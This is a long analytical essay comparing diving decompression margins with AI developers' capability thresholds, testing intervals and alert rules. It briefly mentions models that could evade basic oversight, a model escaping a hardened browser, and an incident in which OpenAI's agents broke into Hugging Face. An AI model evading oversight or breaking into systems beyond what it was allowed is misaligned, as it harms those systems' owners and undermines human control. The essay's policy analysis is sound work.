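All this depended on turning "sixfold" into a test result. For autonomous abilities, Anthropic listed five sample tasks that would each take a human expert about two to eight hours, such as writing a simple program that spreads across undefended computers. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, so a model with a 10% success rate per try would pass a given task about 65% of the time. The test triggered if the model passed at least half the tasks, and Anthropic wrote that it chose this "conservative 50% threshold" to implement the buffer.

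Nothing in the policy connected the 50% mark to a factor of six. The main text also defined the dangerous level itself as a 50% success rate on the same tasks, which left no obvious room for a buffer. The policy could be read more charitably as defining the dangerous level over all tasks of that kind, with the five tasks as only a sample. But a participant in the discussion under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical commentary on the policy's later revision, pointed out that a model able to pass half of all such tasks would then have an even chance of passing two or fewer of any five, which would not set off the alarm. Even a model able to pass 60% of them would fail to set it off about a third of the time.

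### Why Anthropic dropped the number

In October 2024, Anthropic removed the sixfold buffer. It explained that specific methods become outdated as research advances, and that the science of evaluation was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer" it should require, though it called such predictions an aspiration. The company also gave up fixed tests because they might miss new risks or trigger too early, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance.

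Anthropic replaced the number with a requirement for staff to argue that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. Staff had to identify the most likely ways the model could contribute to harm and show by testing that it lacked the necessary skills. They had to try as hard to bring out those skills as a realistic attacker would, including on versions of the model without safety training. They also had to forecast informally how much further training and better techniques would improve the results before the next full assessment.

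The argument had to leave a margin for improvements that a moderately well-funded group could make after stealing the model or fine-tuning it through Anthropic's products. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the argument was good enough. If it wasn't, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed the threshold and strengthen its safeguards. This rightly put the burden of proof on showing that the model was safe.

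The revision kept the fourfold testing interval, so Anthropic still limited how far a model could advance between full assessments. But it no longer specified a margin that had to cover this advance. If a model was barely below a threshold, the officer could limit further training to less than fourfold, but did not have to.

Anthropic's July 2026 policy does not restore a numerical margin. Anthropic writes that it can't yet say in much detail, in advance, which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold. It asks for strong arguments instead, and commits to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

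Anthropic was right that it couldn't justify a margin of six over five or ten. Every limit with a poorly validated harm model has this problem, including the diver's choice of 85 over 80. Not knowing the right size of a margin is a reason to publish a rough figure with its assumptions, and probably to make the margin larger. A company that writes "sufficiently far" has also chosen a distance, but outsiders can't see what it is.

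### How far tests fall short of full ability

The size of the margin depends first on how much ability the tests miss. After testing Claude 3 Opus in 2024, Anthropic's evaluators wrote that they had probably missed a good deal of the model's ability. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes them as expecting that more fine-tuning and better prompts and tools could make it much more capable. Their way of removing its refusals was also worse than training a version without refusals from the start, and might have damaged the abilities they wanted to measure. Later that year, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.

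The commentary cites this as a reason to doubt the company's view that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. An Anthropic employee replied that the under-elicitation had been significant, but that the model was so far from the thresholds that better methods were unlikely to have made it cross them. That defence is sound if the distance was large, but it weakens with each generation because more capable models are closer to the thresholds.

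The gap can be enormous on a single test. In 2024, Google's Project Naptime gave language models better tools for finding software flaws, and the score on one class of problems in a public cybersecurity test rose from 5% to 100%. This was an extreme case, since the test's creators had made no effort at elicitation, but it shows that a very low score may reflect poor elicitation more than the model's limits.

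These examples come from models now several generations old. Testers have improved since then, but newer models can still score below their real ability, as Claude Mythos 5 apparently did when it skipped small steps on the virology task.

Elicitation also has no natural end point. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2024) says it is impossible to guarantee that testers have brought out every relevant ability, and that there is no clear line between trying extremely hard to elicit a dangerous skill and training the model to have it. Developers must therefore choose whose effort to match. A margin large enough for a lone user with a clever prompt may be far too small for a well-funded group that has stolen the model and can retrain it.

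### How much a model gains before the next test

Growth between tests is easier to estimate, at least as an average. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of leading models grew about 35-fold a year from 2018 to early 2024. It multiplied three annual gains: 4.2-fold from more training computation, 2.8-fold from more efficient algorithms, and threefold from improvements after the main training, such as fine-tuning and better tools.

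At that rate, effective compute grows 2.4-fold in three months and 5.9-fold in six, so the old buffer covered about six months of progress. The 2024 policy allowed about a month for a full assessment, during which effective compute would grow 1.3-fold. That growth would have used up most of the factor of 1.5 that remained after a fourfold interval, leaving very little for abilities that the testers had missed.

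The 2024 revision also widened the possible gap between assessments. It required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months of improvements made after the main training, which effective compute no longer counted. Before either condition applied, a model could gain just under fourfold from effective compute and 1.7-fold from the later improvements, or 6.9-fold in total. That is more than the buffer Anthropic had just abandoned. Under the old three-month rule, the same calculation gives 5.3-fold.

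The estimate is rough. Anthropic called the figure for post-training gains informal, and the critical commentary suggests that threefold may be too high. If the gain were twofold, total growth would be about 24-fold a year, or nearly fivefold in six months. The rate can also change. One threshold in Anthropic's July 2026 policy concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much as two did before. A sixfold buffer that lasts about six months at 35-fold a year would then last only three. A developer should therefore recalculate its margin when the pace changes, or set its testing interval by capability rather than by the calendar.

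Smooth growth in effective compute can also produce sudden changes in capability. For example, two models released in the same month were the first to complete the simulated network attack. Anthropic wrote in its 2024 reflections that it hoped to predict precisely how much more capable the next generation would be in a given area. Until someone can do that, even a well-measured growth rate only roughly predicts when a dangerous ability will appear.

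### Working out a margin

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer believes a model becomes dangerous at some level D of effective compute. Its testers may underestimate a model's abilities so much that it appears to have used only a third of its true effective compute. The developer also expects its models' effective compute to grow fourfold before the next test. How far below D should the test trigger?

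The simplest approach is to multiply the two factors, which gives a margin of 12. A model that appears to be at D/12 may really be at D/4, in which case it will have reached D by the next test.

Multiplying the threefold and fourfold factors to get a twelvefold margin looks too cautious by the usual standards for combining measurement errors. Two independent errors are rarely both at their worst, so engineers often take the square root of the sum of their squares. For errors that multiply, they do this on a logarithmic scale. Threefold is 1.58 doublings and fourfold is 2, so the combined error is √(1.58² + 2²) = 2.55 doublings, or a factor of 5.9. Using this method would halve the margin to about the size of Anthropic's old buffer, although Anthropic did not derive its figure this way.

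The shortcut is wrong here because it assumes that each quantity is as likely to fall above its estimate as below it, so that an error in one may cancel an error in the other. The expected growth is a deliberate increase, since a developer trains its next model to be more capable, and luck in the elicitation won't cancel it. With a margin of six, a model that appears to be just under the trigger may really be at D/2. Fourfold growth would then take it to 2D, twice the dangerous level, before anyone tested it again.

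Only the uncertainty about growth belongs under the square root. Suppose the fourfold estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, which is 0.58 doublings. Combined with the threefold elicitation error, this gives 1.69 doublings, or a factor of 3.2. The developer then multiplies by the expected growth:

| Method | Calculation | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything | 3 × 4 | 12 |
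| Treat both as independent errors | 2^√(1.58² + 2²) | 5.9 |
| Count expected growth in full and combine only the errors | 4 × 3.2 | 13 |

The last method is the most defensible of the three, and its result is close to the first method's. It may still allow too little for elicitation errors, which nearly all run in the same direction. If testers usually underestimate capability by a factor of two and occasionally by a factor of three, the usual factor of two should also be counted in full.

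With 35-fold growth a year, a margin of 13 requires the developer to act almost nine months before the model would reach D. The developer can justify a smaller margin by improving the inputs used to set it. Testing after every twofold increase instead of every fourfold one would reduce the margin to about 6.4. In 2023, Anthropic suggested that more dangerous levels might need a test at every doubling. Better elicitation would also reduce the margin, though the developer can't be sure by how much until someone gets more out of the same model.

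### The errors this margin leaves out

The calculation assumes that D is correct. If danger begins at a tenth of D, the developer needs a further factor of ten, because the factor of 13 covers only elicitation and growth. The total would be 130, or about 16 months of progress at the same rate. All these numbers are invented, but the developer can partly check the ones for elicitation and growth by retesting an old model with better methods and comparing its growth forecasts with what happened. It can't check D without evidence about harm.

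The little evidence available comes from parts of the harm model. In the laboratory trial, the experts' forecast for the novices with AI was about five times too high. This error was on the cautious side, like the Navy's threefold one. Two examples from different fields aren't enough to predict the direction of the next error, and the laboratory forecast covered only one stage of an attack. But the European code's reference to the accuracy of past assessments concerns this kind of record, and a developer that kept one would eventually have some basis for a numerical margin.

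The margin also doesn't cover the third uncertainty in the code, the failure of safeguards. Effective compute measures what a model can do, which doesn't change when somebody finds a way past its refusals. A developer that has crossed a threshold and relies on safeguards therefore needs a separate margin, in a different unit. Suppose its testers get past the safeguards in one attempt out of 100, and it thinks skilled attackers might succeed three times as often. It should ask whether the risk would be acceptable if three attempts in 100 succeeded.

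For these reasons, a single combined factor is a poor way to report a margin. If a developer publishes only a combined factor of 13, readers can't tell that none of it covers a mistake about where danger begins. Listing the parts separately, as a factor of 3.2 for errors in testing and growth forecasts, a factor of 4 for expected growth, and no allowance for errors in the harm model, lets a biosecurity expert object to the last item without disputing the others.

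### A fixed number or a fresh judgement

In its 2024 reflections, before it dropped the buffer, Anthropic wrote that fixing test results in advance helps a company resist pressure to relax its standards when a product is nearly ready. It also conceded that the resulting thresholds might be "somewhat crude or arbitrary".

The best argument for a fixed number is that other people can see when a company breaks it. Under the old three-month rule, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late, and admitted it. Under the 2024 policy, it committed to checking "routinely" whether a full assessment was due, which left no fixed deadline to miss. The commentary on the revision objects that the new procedure amounts to little more than a decision by the chief executive and one other officer. It also applies what it calls the LeCun test, after the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a well-known sceptic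 about catastrophic risk. The test is whether a policy would keep a company safe even if its leaders didn't share the worries behind it. A requirement to be "sufficiently far" from danger fails, because a sceptic would find almost any distance sufficient.

The case for judgement is that a fixed number can misdirect effort. Anthropic found that testing every three months led its teams to test often when they could have been testing better. The 50% mark on five sample tasks was precise and easy to check, but it had no known relation to the buffer it was meant to provide, so a company that kept to it might have been no safer. The commentary's own author similarly concluded that binding a company to specific security controls would waste resources, and preferred broader commitments, with outside auditors to enforce strong versions of them.

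Divers rely on judgement too. DAN argues that a thoughtful diver has far more information about the day's conditions than the computer has, and some computers let divers change the gradient factors during a dive. A diver who has worked harder than planned can lower the high factor, and one who has lost part of their gas supply can raise it and surface sooner, because running out of gas is more dangerous than a somewhat higher chance of DCS. This freedom makes sense because the diver bears both risks, unlike an executive who loosens an AI margin to meet a release date.

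The best arrangement for AI seems to be a fixed minimum margin that judgement can only increase. The developer would publish a factor for each source of error it can estimate, along with the testing interval the factors assume. Its experts could raise the total if a model behaved oddly in testing or a new technique appeared, but they could not reduce it after seeing a result. To lower the minimum, the developer would have to publish its reasons before testing the next model. Under this rule, Anthropic could still have abandoned the factor of six, but it would have had to state the figure that replaced it.

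## Checking that a stricter setting is safer

A rule that lets experts only enlarge a margin assumes that a larger margin is never more dangerous. That assumption can be wrong. Many divers added deep stops to their ascents as extra protection, but when the US Navy compared two ascents of equal length, the one with deeper stops led to about three times as much decompression sickness.

### Why deeper stops looked safer

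Under limits like Haldane's and Bühlmann's, a diver ascends quickly to a fairly shallow first stop, where the nitrogen pressure in the lungs is low, so dissolved gas leaves the tissues fast. Alternative models, called bubble models, calculate bubble growth as well as the amount of dissolved gas, and they put the first stop deeper.

*Redistribution of decompression stop time from shallow to deep stops increases incidence* (Doolette, Gerth and Gault, 2011) explains the reasoning for deep stops. A smaller drop in pressure leaves less excess gas to form bubbles. Any bubbles that do form stay compressed, so they have less surface and take in gas more slowly. Bubbles also slow gas clearance, because the gas inside them no longer helps drive dissolved gas into the blood. Preventing bubbles early should therefore help for the rest of the ascent.

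Some divers' experience seemed to support this. Imbert and colleagues describe Richard Pyle, a scientist who collected fish on deep dives and had to stop on the way up to puncture their swim bladders. He felt less tired after those dives. In *Deep Stops*, Bennett, Marroni and Cronjé asked whether an extra stop could "build in another safety margin". In *A deep stop during decompression from 82 fsw (25 m)*, Marroni, Bennett and colleagues reported that such a stop led to fewer bubbles and lower gas pressure in fast tissues.

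Gradient factors let divers with Bühlmann computers do the same. According to the diving instructor John Adsit, Baker created them to add deep stops to Bühlmann's algorithm. In the earlier example of 25 minutes at 30 metres, setting the low factor to 30 moved the first stop for the 8-minute compartment from 3 metres to 12 metres.

By contrast, a slow compartment with a half-time of 111 minutes holds only 1.08 bar of nitrogen when this diver starts to ascend. The nitrogen pressure in the lungs is 1.69 bar at 12 metres, 1.45 bar at 9 metres and 1.22 bar at 6 metres, so the compartment keeps absorbing gas at all three stops. It begins to lose gas only at 3 metres, where the pressure in the lungs is 0.98 bar. Whether the deeper stops help depends on which tissues cause the illness, and that can't be determined from the low factor.

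### Two ascents of 174 minutes

The Navy had reason to find out because its new air tables required much longer decompression than the old ones for a small reduction in estimated risk, and, according to a bubble model, moving some of the stop time deeper would cut the risk substantially.

Doolette later explained the design to critics on a diving forum. If one ascent has deeper stops and also takes longer, nobody can tell which difference mattered, so both ascents had to take the same time. The dive also had to be risky enough to injure some people, because without injuries the trial could not show whether one ascent was safer.

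The researchers chose a dive of 30 minutes at 52 metres on air, followed by 174 minutes of decompression stops. The shallow schedule, from the Navy's Thalmann algorithm, began its stops at 12 metres and spent 93 minutes at 3 metres. The deep schedule, from a bubble model, began at 21 metres and spent 72 minutes at 3 metres. The researchers picked this dive partly because a bubble model and a gas-content model gave different predictions about which schedule was safer.

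Eighty-one Navy divers, all men, made 390 dives in a flooded chamber. They pedalled underwater bicycles at depth, wearing shorts and T-shirts, and grew cold on the way up. The researchers alternated the schedules by week rather than assigning them at random. They planned 375 dives on each schedule, but would stop halfway if the deep schedule had done significantly worse.

There were 3 cases of DCS in 192 dives with shallow stops and 11 in 198 dives with deep stops. If both schedules had the same risk, a split at least this unfavourable to deep stops would occur about 3% of the time (one-sided Fisher exact test). On review, the researchers excluded one deep-stop case because its symptoms had begun 27 hours after surfacing, which raised that probability to just under 5%.

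| Schedule | Bubble model's estimate | Gas-content model's estimate | Observed after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow stops | 6.2% | 4.4% | 1.6% (3 of 192) |
| Deep stops | 3.7% | 5.9% | 5.1% (10 of 198) |

The bubble model ranked the schedules' risks in the wrong order and overestimated the risk of the shallow schedule. If its estimate for that schedule had been right, there would have been only about a 0.2% chance of three or fewer cases. The gas-content model ranked the risks correctly, though it also overestimated the risk of the shallow schedule.

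This is good evidence that the deep schedule was no safer, and weaker evidence that it was more dangerous. With only 13 cases, its true risk could be anything from about 0.9 to 12 times that of the other schedule. A two-sided test, which also counts equally uneven splits in the other direction, gives a p-value of about 9%. Trials that stop early because of a striking difference also tend to exaggerate it. But the Navy would have changed its tables only if deep stops had clearly done better, so the result was enough for that decision.

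The divers and doctors knew which schedule each dive followed, which could have influenced how they judged a sore joint. Bubble grades don't depend on anyone reporting pain, and they were also higher after the deep schedule, with a median peak of 3 out of 4, compared with 2 after the other schedule.

The half-time equation gives a plausible explanation. On arrival at the first stop, a fast compartment with a 7-minute half-time has an excess of about 1.2 bar on the deep schedule and 1.9 bar on the shallow one. The lower excess on the deep schedule is the benefit that bubble theory predicted. But a slow compartment with a 111-minute half-time surfaces with an excess of about 0.35 bar after the deep schedule and 0.21 bar after the shallow one. Doolette and colleagues conclude that the additional bubbles must have formed in slower tissues. They inferred this from calculated pressures, since nobody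 measured the gas in the divers' tissues.

### Objections from supporters of deep stops

A developer of deep-stop models at Los Alamos National Laboratory, quoted in the forum thread *Deep Stops Increases DCS*, objected that divers had used such tables and computers for decades without reported problems. He also cited a comparison in which both kinds of computer had almost equal, low rates of DCS. (The laboratory licensed its models, as he mentioned, so it was not a neutral party.)

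Doolette's answer to this kind of evidence was that a thousand dives without a case of decompression sickness on each of two schedules would show only that both were very low-risk, and probably that both were inefficient. The field record suggests that deep stops are not disastrous in ordinary use, but it can hardly show that they add safety.

Others objected that technical divers don't follow schedules like the ones the Navy tested. *Deep Stops Increases DCS* replied that the trial tested the strategy of moving stop time deeper, not a particular profile. That is fair, but a trial at one depth, for one duration and with one gas can't settle the question for all diving. Doolette and colleagues tried to extend the result by computing 504,271 ways to distribute the 174 minutes. They found it unlikely that any deeper schedule would do noticeably better than the shallow one. However, they used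 only compartments that agreed with the trial's outcome, so the calculation isn't independent evidence.

Some supporters of deep stops said the deep schedule should have had more shallow time to make up for the gas absorbed on the way up. That might well have made it safer. But deep stops were attractive because they were supposed to save shallow time, and adding more would give up that advantage.

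Studies of bubbles have had mixed results, and Imbert and colleagues show how much those results depend on total time. A deep stop appeared to reduce bubbles after 25-metre dives, but that experiment had also changed the shallow stops. When a later study compared three minutes deep plus four minutes shallow with seven minutes shallow, the shallow stop alone did better.

Imbert and his co-authors also report a 2026 experiment in which technical divers spent 40 minutes at 40 metres breathing trimix, a mixture of helium, nitrogen and oxygen. Those who began their stops at 21 metres had fewer bubbles than those who began at 9 metres. But the deeper stops also let them switch earlier to a gas with more oxygen, which clears nitrogen and helium faster. Deep stops may be useful in such dives, and they are right not to call every deeper stop harmful, but we can't tell from bubble counts whether the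 stops prevent illness.

### The settings that match trusted tables

In 2018 the Belgian military issued its divers a commercial computer with default gradient factors of 30/70. In *Decompression Safety*, Neal Pollock calls deep stops the best example of a cautious practice that backfires, and treats a low factor (the first number) of 30 or more as the choice of divers who don't believe in deep stops.

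De Ridder, Pattyn and colleagues (2023) found in *Selecting optimal air diving gradient factors for Belgian military divers* that a gradient factor of 30 was already low enough to produce deep stops. They programmed Bühlmann's model and tried every pair of factors from 30 to 100 in steps of 5. For each dive, they chose the pair whose ascent came closest to a table the Belgian navy trusted, either the US Navy's or the Canadian military's.

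The best low factor was always 100, which adds no depth to the first stop. Only the high factor had to come down, to between 75 and 90 for the Canadian tables. The computer doesn't accept a low factor above the high one, so the researchers advised Belgian divers to use 90/90. They advised divers who wanted more margin to lower both factors together, but not below 75/75.

On the dive from the Navy trial, 30/70 gave deeper stops and more excess gas in the slow compartments, much as the Navy's deep schedule had. De Ridder and his co-authors conclude that the default could raise the risk of DCS. This is possible, but the simulation is weak evidence for it. The 30/70 ascent was over 50 minutes shorter than either Navy schedule, so some of the additional gas came from the shorter ascent rather than the deeper stops. A setting of 30/70 also lengthens the shallow stops compared with 90/90, because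 its high factor is lower. Finding out which is safer would require comparing settings that give the same total time, as the Navy did.

The choice of table also matters. The shallow schedule in the Navy trial corresponds to a high factor of 40, but the Navy's later, shorter schedule for the same dive corresponds to 80. De Ridder and colleagues know of no large trial of gradient factors. For single air dives down to 60 metres, their work does support adding margin by lowering the high factor, because there is no good evidence that a very low first factor adds any.

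### Testing often or testing well

AI developers also have limited time. When Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six in 2024, it said the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

This closely resembles the deep-stop problem. Staff who spend time on the next quarterly test have less time for elicitation, just as the early stops in the Navy's deep schedule left less of the same 174 minutes for later stops.

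The margin calculation shows how much testing would have to improve for a six-month interval between full assessments to need no larger a margin than a three-month one. Anthropic's own estimates imply that a model could improve up to 5.3-fold in three months and up to 6.9-fold in six. If rushed tests make a model look a third as capable as it is, the three-month rule requires a margin of 3 × 5.3, or about 16. The six-month rule requires the same margin if better testing reduces the underestimate from threefold to about 2.3-fold. That improvement seems achievable, given the under-elicitation that an Anthropic employee acknowledged in the discussion under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*.

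Anthropic didn't publish how much its quarterly tests had missed, so outsiders can't check its claim that the longer interval was safer and not just more convenient. The company could settle this by retesting an old model with its newer methods and publishing the difference. It could also run a quick test every three months and a thorough one every six, as long as the quick test didn't grow longer over time.

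### When one company waits and others don't

Anthropic argues that one company's pause can make the world less safe, and gives this as a reason for no longer promising to hold its own models' risk to an acceptable level regardless of what its rivals do. If careful developers stopped, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

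Whether a pause backfires depends partly on where users go. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company's model would lead to 10 serious misuses a year, and that the same users would commit 30 with a rival's less protected model. If the careful company pauses, total misuse rises only if more than a third of those users move to the rival. Attackers who can choose would probably be using the less protected model already, so a pause might have little effect on misuse either way. The loss of influence over research and regulation is a better argument against pausing, but much harder to measure.

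Anthropic writes that the situation "has not yet arisen", so the claim is a forecast. If it had a clear lead with a highly capable model, it would require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and would delay development if necessary. It would also delay if all relevant competitors had strong safety measures and its own fell short. But it expects that in many cases it won't know enough to tell whether these conditions hold, and a company in doubt has a commercial reason to decide that they don't. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

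*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by someone at Anthropic, points out that earlier versions of the policy had already warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. That makes the change less surprising, but it isn't evidence that a pause would backfire.

### Keeping a powerful model from defenders

In cybersecurity, the same model can help both attackers and defenders. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical threshold. A model can meet that threshold by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and building working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. It also said it believes such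 models should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers do.

If nobody outside the company could use the model, some software flaws would stay open for longer, and attackers with another model might find them. There is some evidence that flaws would stay open longer, since one AI project had already found 203 in widely used software and maintainers can fix a flaw only once they know about it. OpenAI does not estimate how much defenders would lose from a restriction or how much attackers would gain without one.

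The argument also doesn't justify releasing the model to everybody at once. A developer can give the maintainers of important software access first and withhold the model from everyone else until the maintainers have repaired the worst flaws. Small organisations might have to wait, which is a real drawback, but it is a reason to widen access for defenders.

The diving result is better supported than any of these claims. It comes from a controlled comparison in which people got ill, and both models' predictions were recorded before the first dive. The AI claims come mostly from companies that benefit from looser limits. They may be right, but they resemble the case for deep stops before the Navy trial, which relied on a plausible mechanism and failed when tested. The opposite claim, that a pause by one company reduces the risk, hasn't had a comparable test either.

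### A check for a proposed margin

Before adopting a stricter setting, its proposers should write down what it displaces, which harm it could increase and what observation would reveal that. For the cases in this section, the answers might look like this:

| Stricter setting | What it displaces | Harm it could increase | Observation that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper first stops | Time at shallow stops | DCS from slower tissues | More DCS than on a shallow schedule of equal length |
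| Testing every three months, not six | Work on elicitation | Release of a model whose dangerous abilities went unnoticed | Thorough retests of old models find much that the frequent tests missed |
| One company delays its model | Its users and its influence | Misuse of less protected models | Users move to such models during the delay, and misuse there rises |
| Keeping a cyber-capable model private | Defenders' access | Attacks through unrepaired flaws | Attackers exploit flaws that the private model could have found |

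What the stricter setting displaces is usually the easiest thing to identify, and knowing it often helps in designing a better margin. For example, a diver can lower the high gradient factor without adding deep stops, and a developer can restrict a model while giving defenders early access.

People who oppose a margin should have to fill in the same row. Otherwise they could object to any limit just by saying "this could backfire." If they can't name an observation that would prove them wrong, their objection deserves little weight, especially when the margin guards against irreversible harm.

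## Setting the alert threshold and acting on unclear results

A developer that has chosen a margin must still decide which result counts as a warning, how often to check for one, who will judge it, and what must follow. If it leaves these points open, its staff will settle them when a model is nearly ready for release, which is when the company has the most to lose from a warning.

### How an alert works at Google DeepMind

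Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers most of these points. Its main capability thresholds, called critical capability levels, are the levels at which a model could contribute to severe harm without safeguards. To define a level, the company traces the main routes from a model to the harm and identifies the smallest set of abilities a model would need. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model is at the critical level if it gives people with low or medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale".

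Version 3.1, from April, added tracked capability levels for harm that is significant but not severe. One of the two levels so far covers the same weapons. The other covers models that understand their own situation and can evade basic oversight so well that the company can't rule out a significant loss of human control.

Staff test how close a model is to a critical level with early warning evaluations, which are based on specific threat scenarios. They give the model tools and extra computing time so that the result reflects what other people could build with it. The company sets an alert threshold to signal that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The threshold need not be a test score and may also draw on expert opinion. The glossary places it "marginally earlier" than the critical level but gives no number.

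A model at a tracked level already poses significant risk, so the company must reduce that risk to an acceptable level before release. A model that sets off an alert may not be dangerous yet, and the alert gives the company time to prepare for later models.

The company fully assesses a new model before first releasing it outside Google, although it may skip this for small, low-risk releases to trusted testers. After further rounds of training, it checks general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size for material improvement. It repeats the full assessment only if the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Under the first version of the framework, in 2024, the company aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Version 3.1 sets no such intervals, so testing mostly follows releases, though the company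 may test more often or move its alert thresholds if progress speeds up.

Early warning is especially hard for one of the critical levels. A model reaches this level once people have used the model to accelerate AI development and progress has sped up substantially, so the evidence appears only after the level has been reached. The company says it may watch its own rate of progress for signs that the level is near.

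The framework leaves approval to "the appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's staff, welcomes the tracked levels but objects that the document doesn't say who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. OpenAI is more specific. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the results and makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The chief executive can also decide without the group. This tells outsiders whom to hold responsible, but that person is also responsible for the company's commercial success.

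### Raising the alert threshold after it goes off

When a model sets off an alert, Google DeepMind assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. Most plans rely mainly on safeguards, such as better protection against theft, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and monitoring its use. But if the company finds that the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the critical level, it may update the alert threshold instead, which will usually mean raising it.

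Raising the alert threshold after a false alarm is sensible up to a point, because an alert set early will produce some false alarms and staff soon ignore an alarm that goes off for every model. But suppose, with invented numbers, that a company sets an alert at 50 points and a model scores 55. A closer look reveals that most of the points came from recalling published facts, so the company raises the alert to 70. If the next model scores 85, the company has lost the whole period between the two models, which it could have spent on safeguards.

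The people who judge the alert work for the company that wants to release the model, and they already know the model's score when they decide where the alert threshold should have been. In its 2019 dive trial, the Navy fixed its rejection rules before the first dive, so the results could not influence them. A developer could get some of the same protection by raising an alert threshold only on evidence from a different test and by publishing the old and new thresholds with its reasons, though the framework requires neither step.

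### Two burdens of proof

When results are unclear, a developer can either wait for evidence that a model is dangerous before adding safeguards, or add them unless the evidence rules danger out. Diving doctors take the second, more cautious approach to suspicious symptoms. They give oxygen before they are sure that a diver has decompression sickness, because oxygen is cheap and fairly harmless, whereas the illness can cause paralysis if untreated.

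The choice mattered for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's written uplift trial measured an uplift just within the range the company considered acceptable, but the true figure could have been above it. A company that waited for proof of danger would have had no reason to act on that result. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) also covers experts' attempts to elicit dangerous help, long virology tasks, and tests of whether the model could get around DNA order screening. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the degree of help that called for its ASL-3 standard, a set of stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It released the model with those safeguards.

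OpenAI took a similar step that summer. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it set out the safeguards and security controls it was preparing. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for users, as its first High model in biology. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the decision precautionary.

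Nobody can say with confidence whether either precaution was necessary. The laboratory trial with novices found no measurable rise in completed work, which suggests both companies may have acted early, but the trial was too small to settle the question.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical in 25 days

Testers can gather better evidence quickly in cybersecurity because they can check whether an attack works. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It had rated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only High. OpenAI moved work with Astra into isolated environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all its use as an agent, including in training.

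OpenAI's 2025 framework says the company should halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. If the company only forecasts that a model will be Critical, the framework requires additional safeguards during development but not a halt. A finding of "cannot rule out" therefore left OpenAI more freedom than a finding of "Critical" would have. The company paused only the work that did not meet its new security controls.

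OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence behind the final rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had been in the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

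On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. It released the model two days later, at first limiting the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the delay as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

The precaution was clearly right here, because without it OpenAI would have spent 25 days working on a Critical model under safeguards meant for a High one. But OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered, and the company held back a large training run until 28 August. Some of this added computing and delay was a response to the recent incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, rather than to the threshold.

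### Three verdicts of "not crossed"

In biology, testers cannot run the attack, and Anthropic has had to make a series of close judgements. It uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the rare experts a group would need to develop a new one.

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 "with some uncertainty". In November, it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2.

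The September verdict depended heavily on a few specialists. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agreed with it, but noted that the tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since late May. On one automated RNA-design task, the reviewers estimated that the human participants had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. If the model would do better with more resources, the comparison understates its ability.

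Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the November model had not crossed the higher threshold, but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. The doubt is serious because a test can correctly place today's model below a threshold without showing that the next model will cross it.

These models are protected even though they were judged not to have crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, whereas organisations must apply to use Mythos. It remains uncertain whether safeguards that suit a CB-1 model would be enough if the company had misjudged CB-2.

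### How probable the danger has to be

Suppose that safeguards cost C, and that they would avert a loss L if the model turned out to be dangerous. If the probability of danger is p, they avert a loss of pL on average. They are worth their cost when pL is greater than C, which means when

p > C/L

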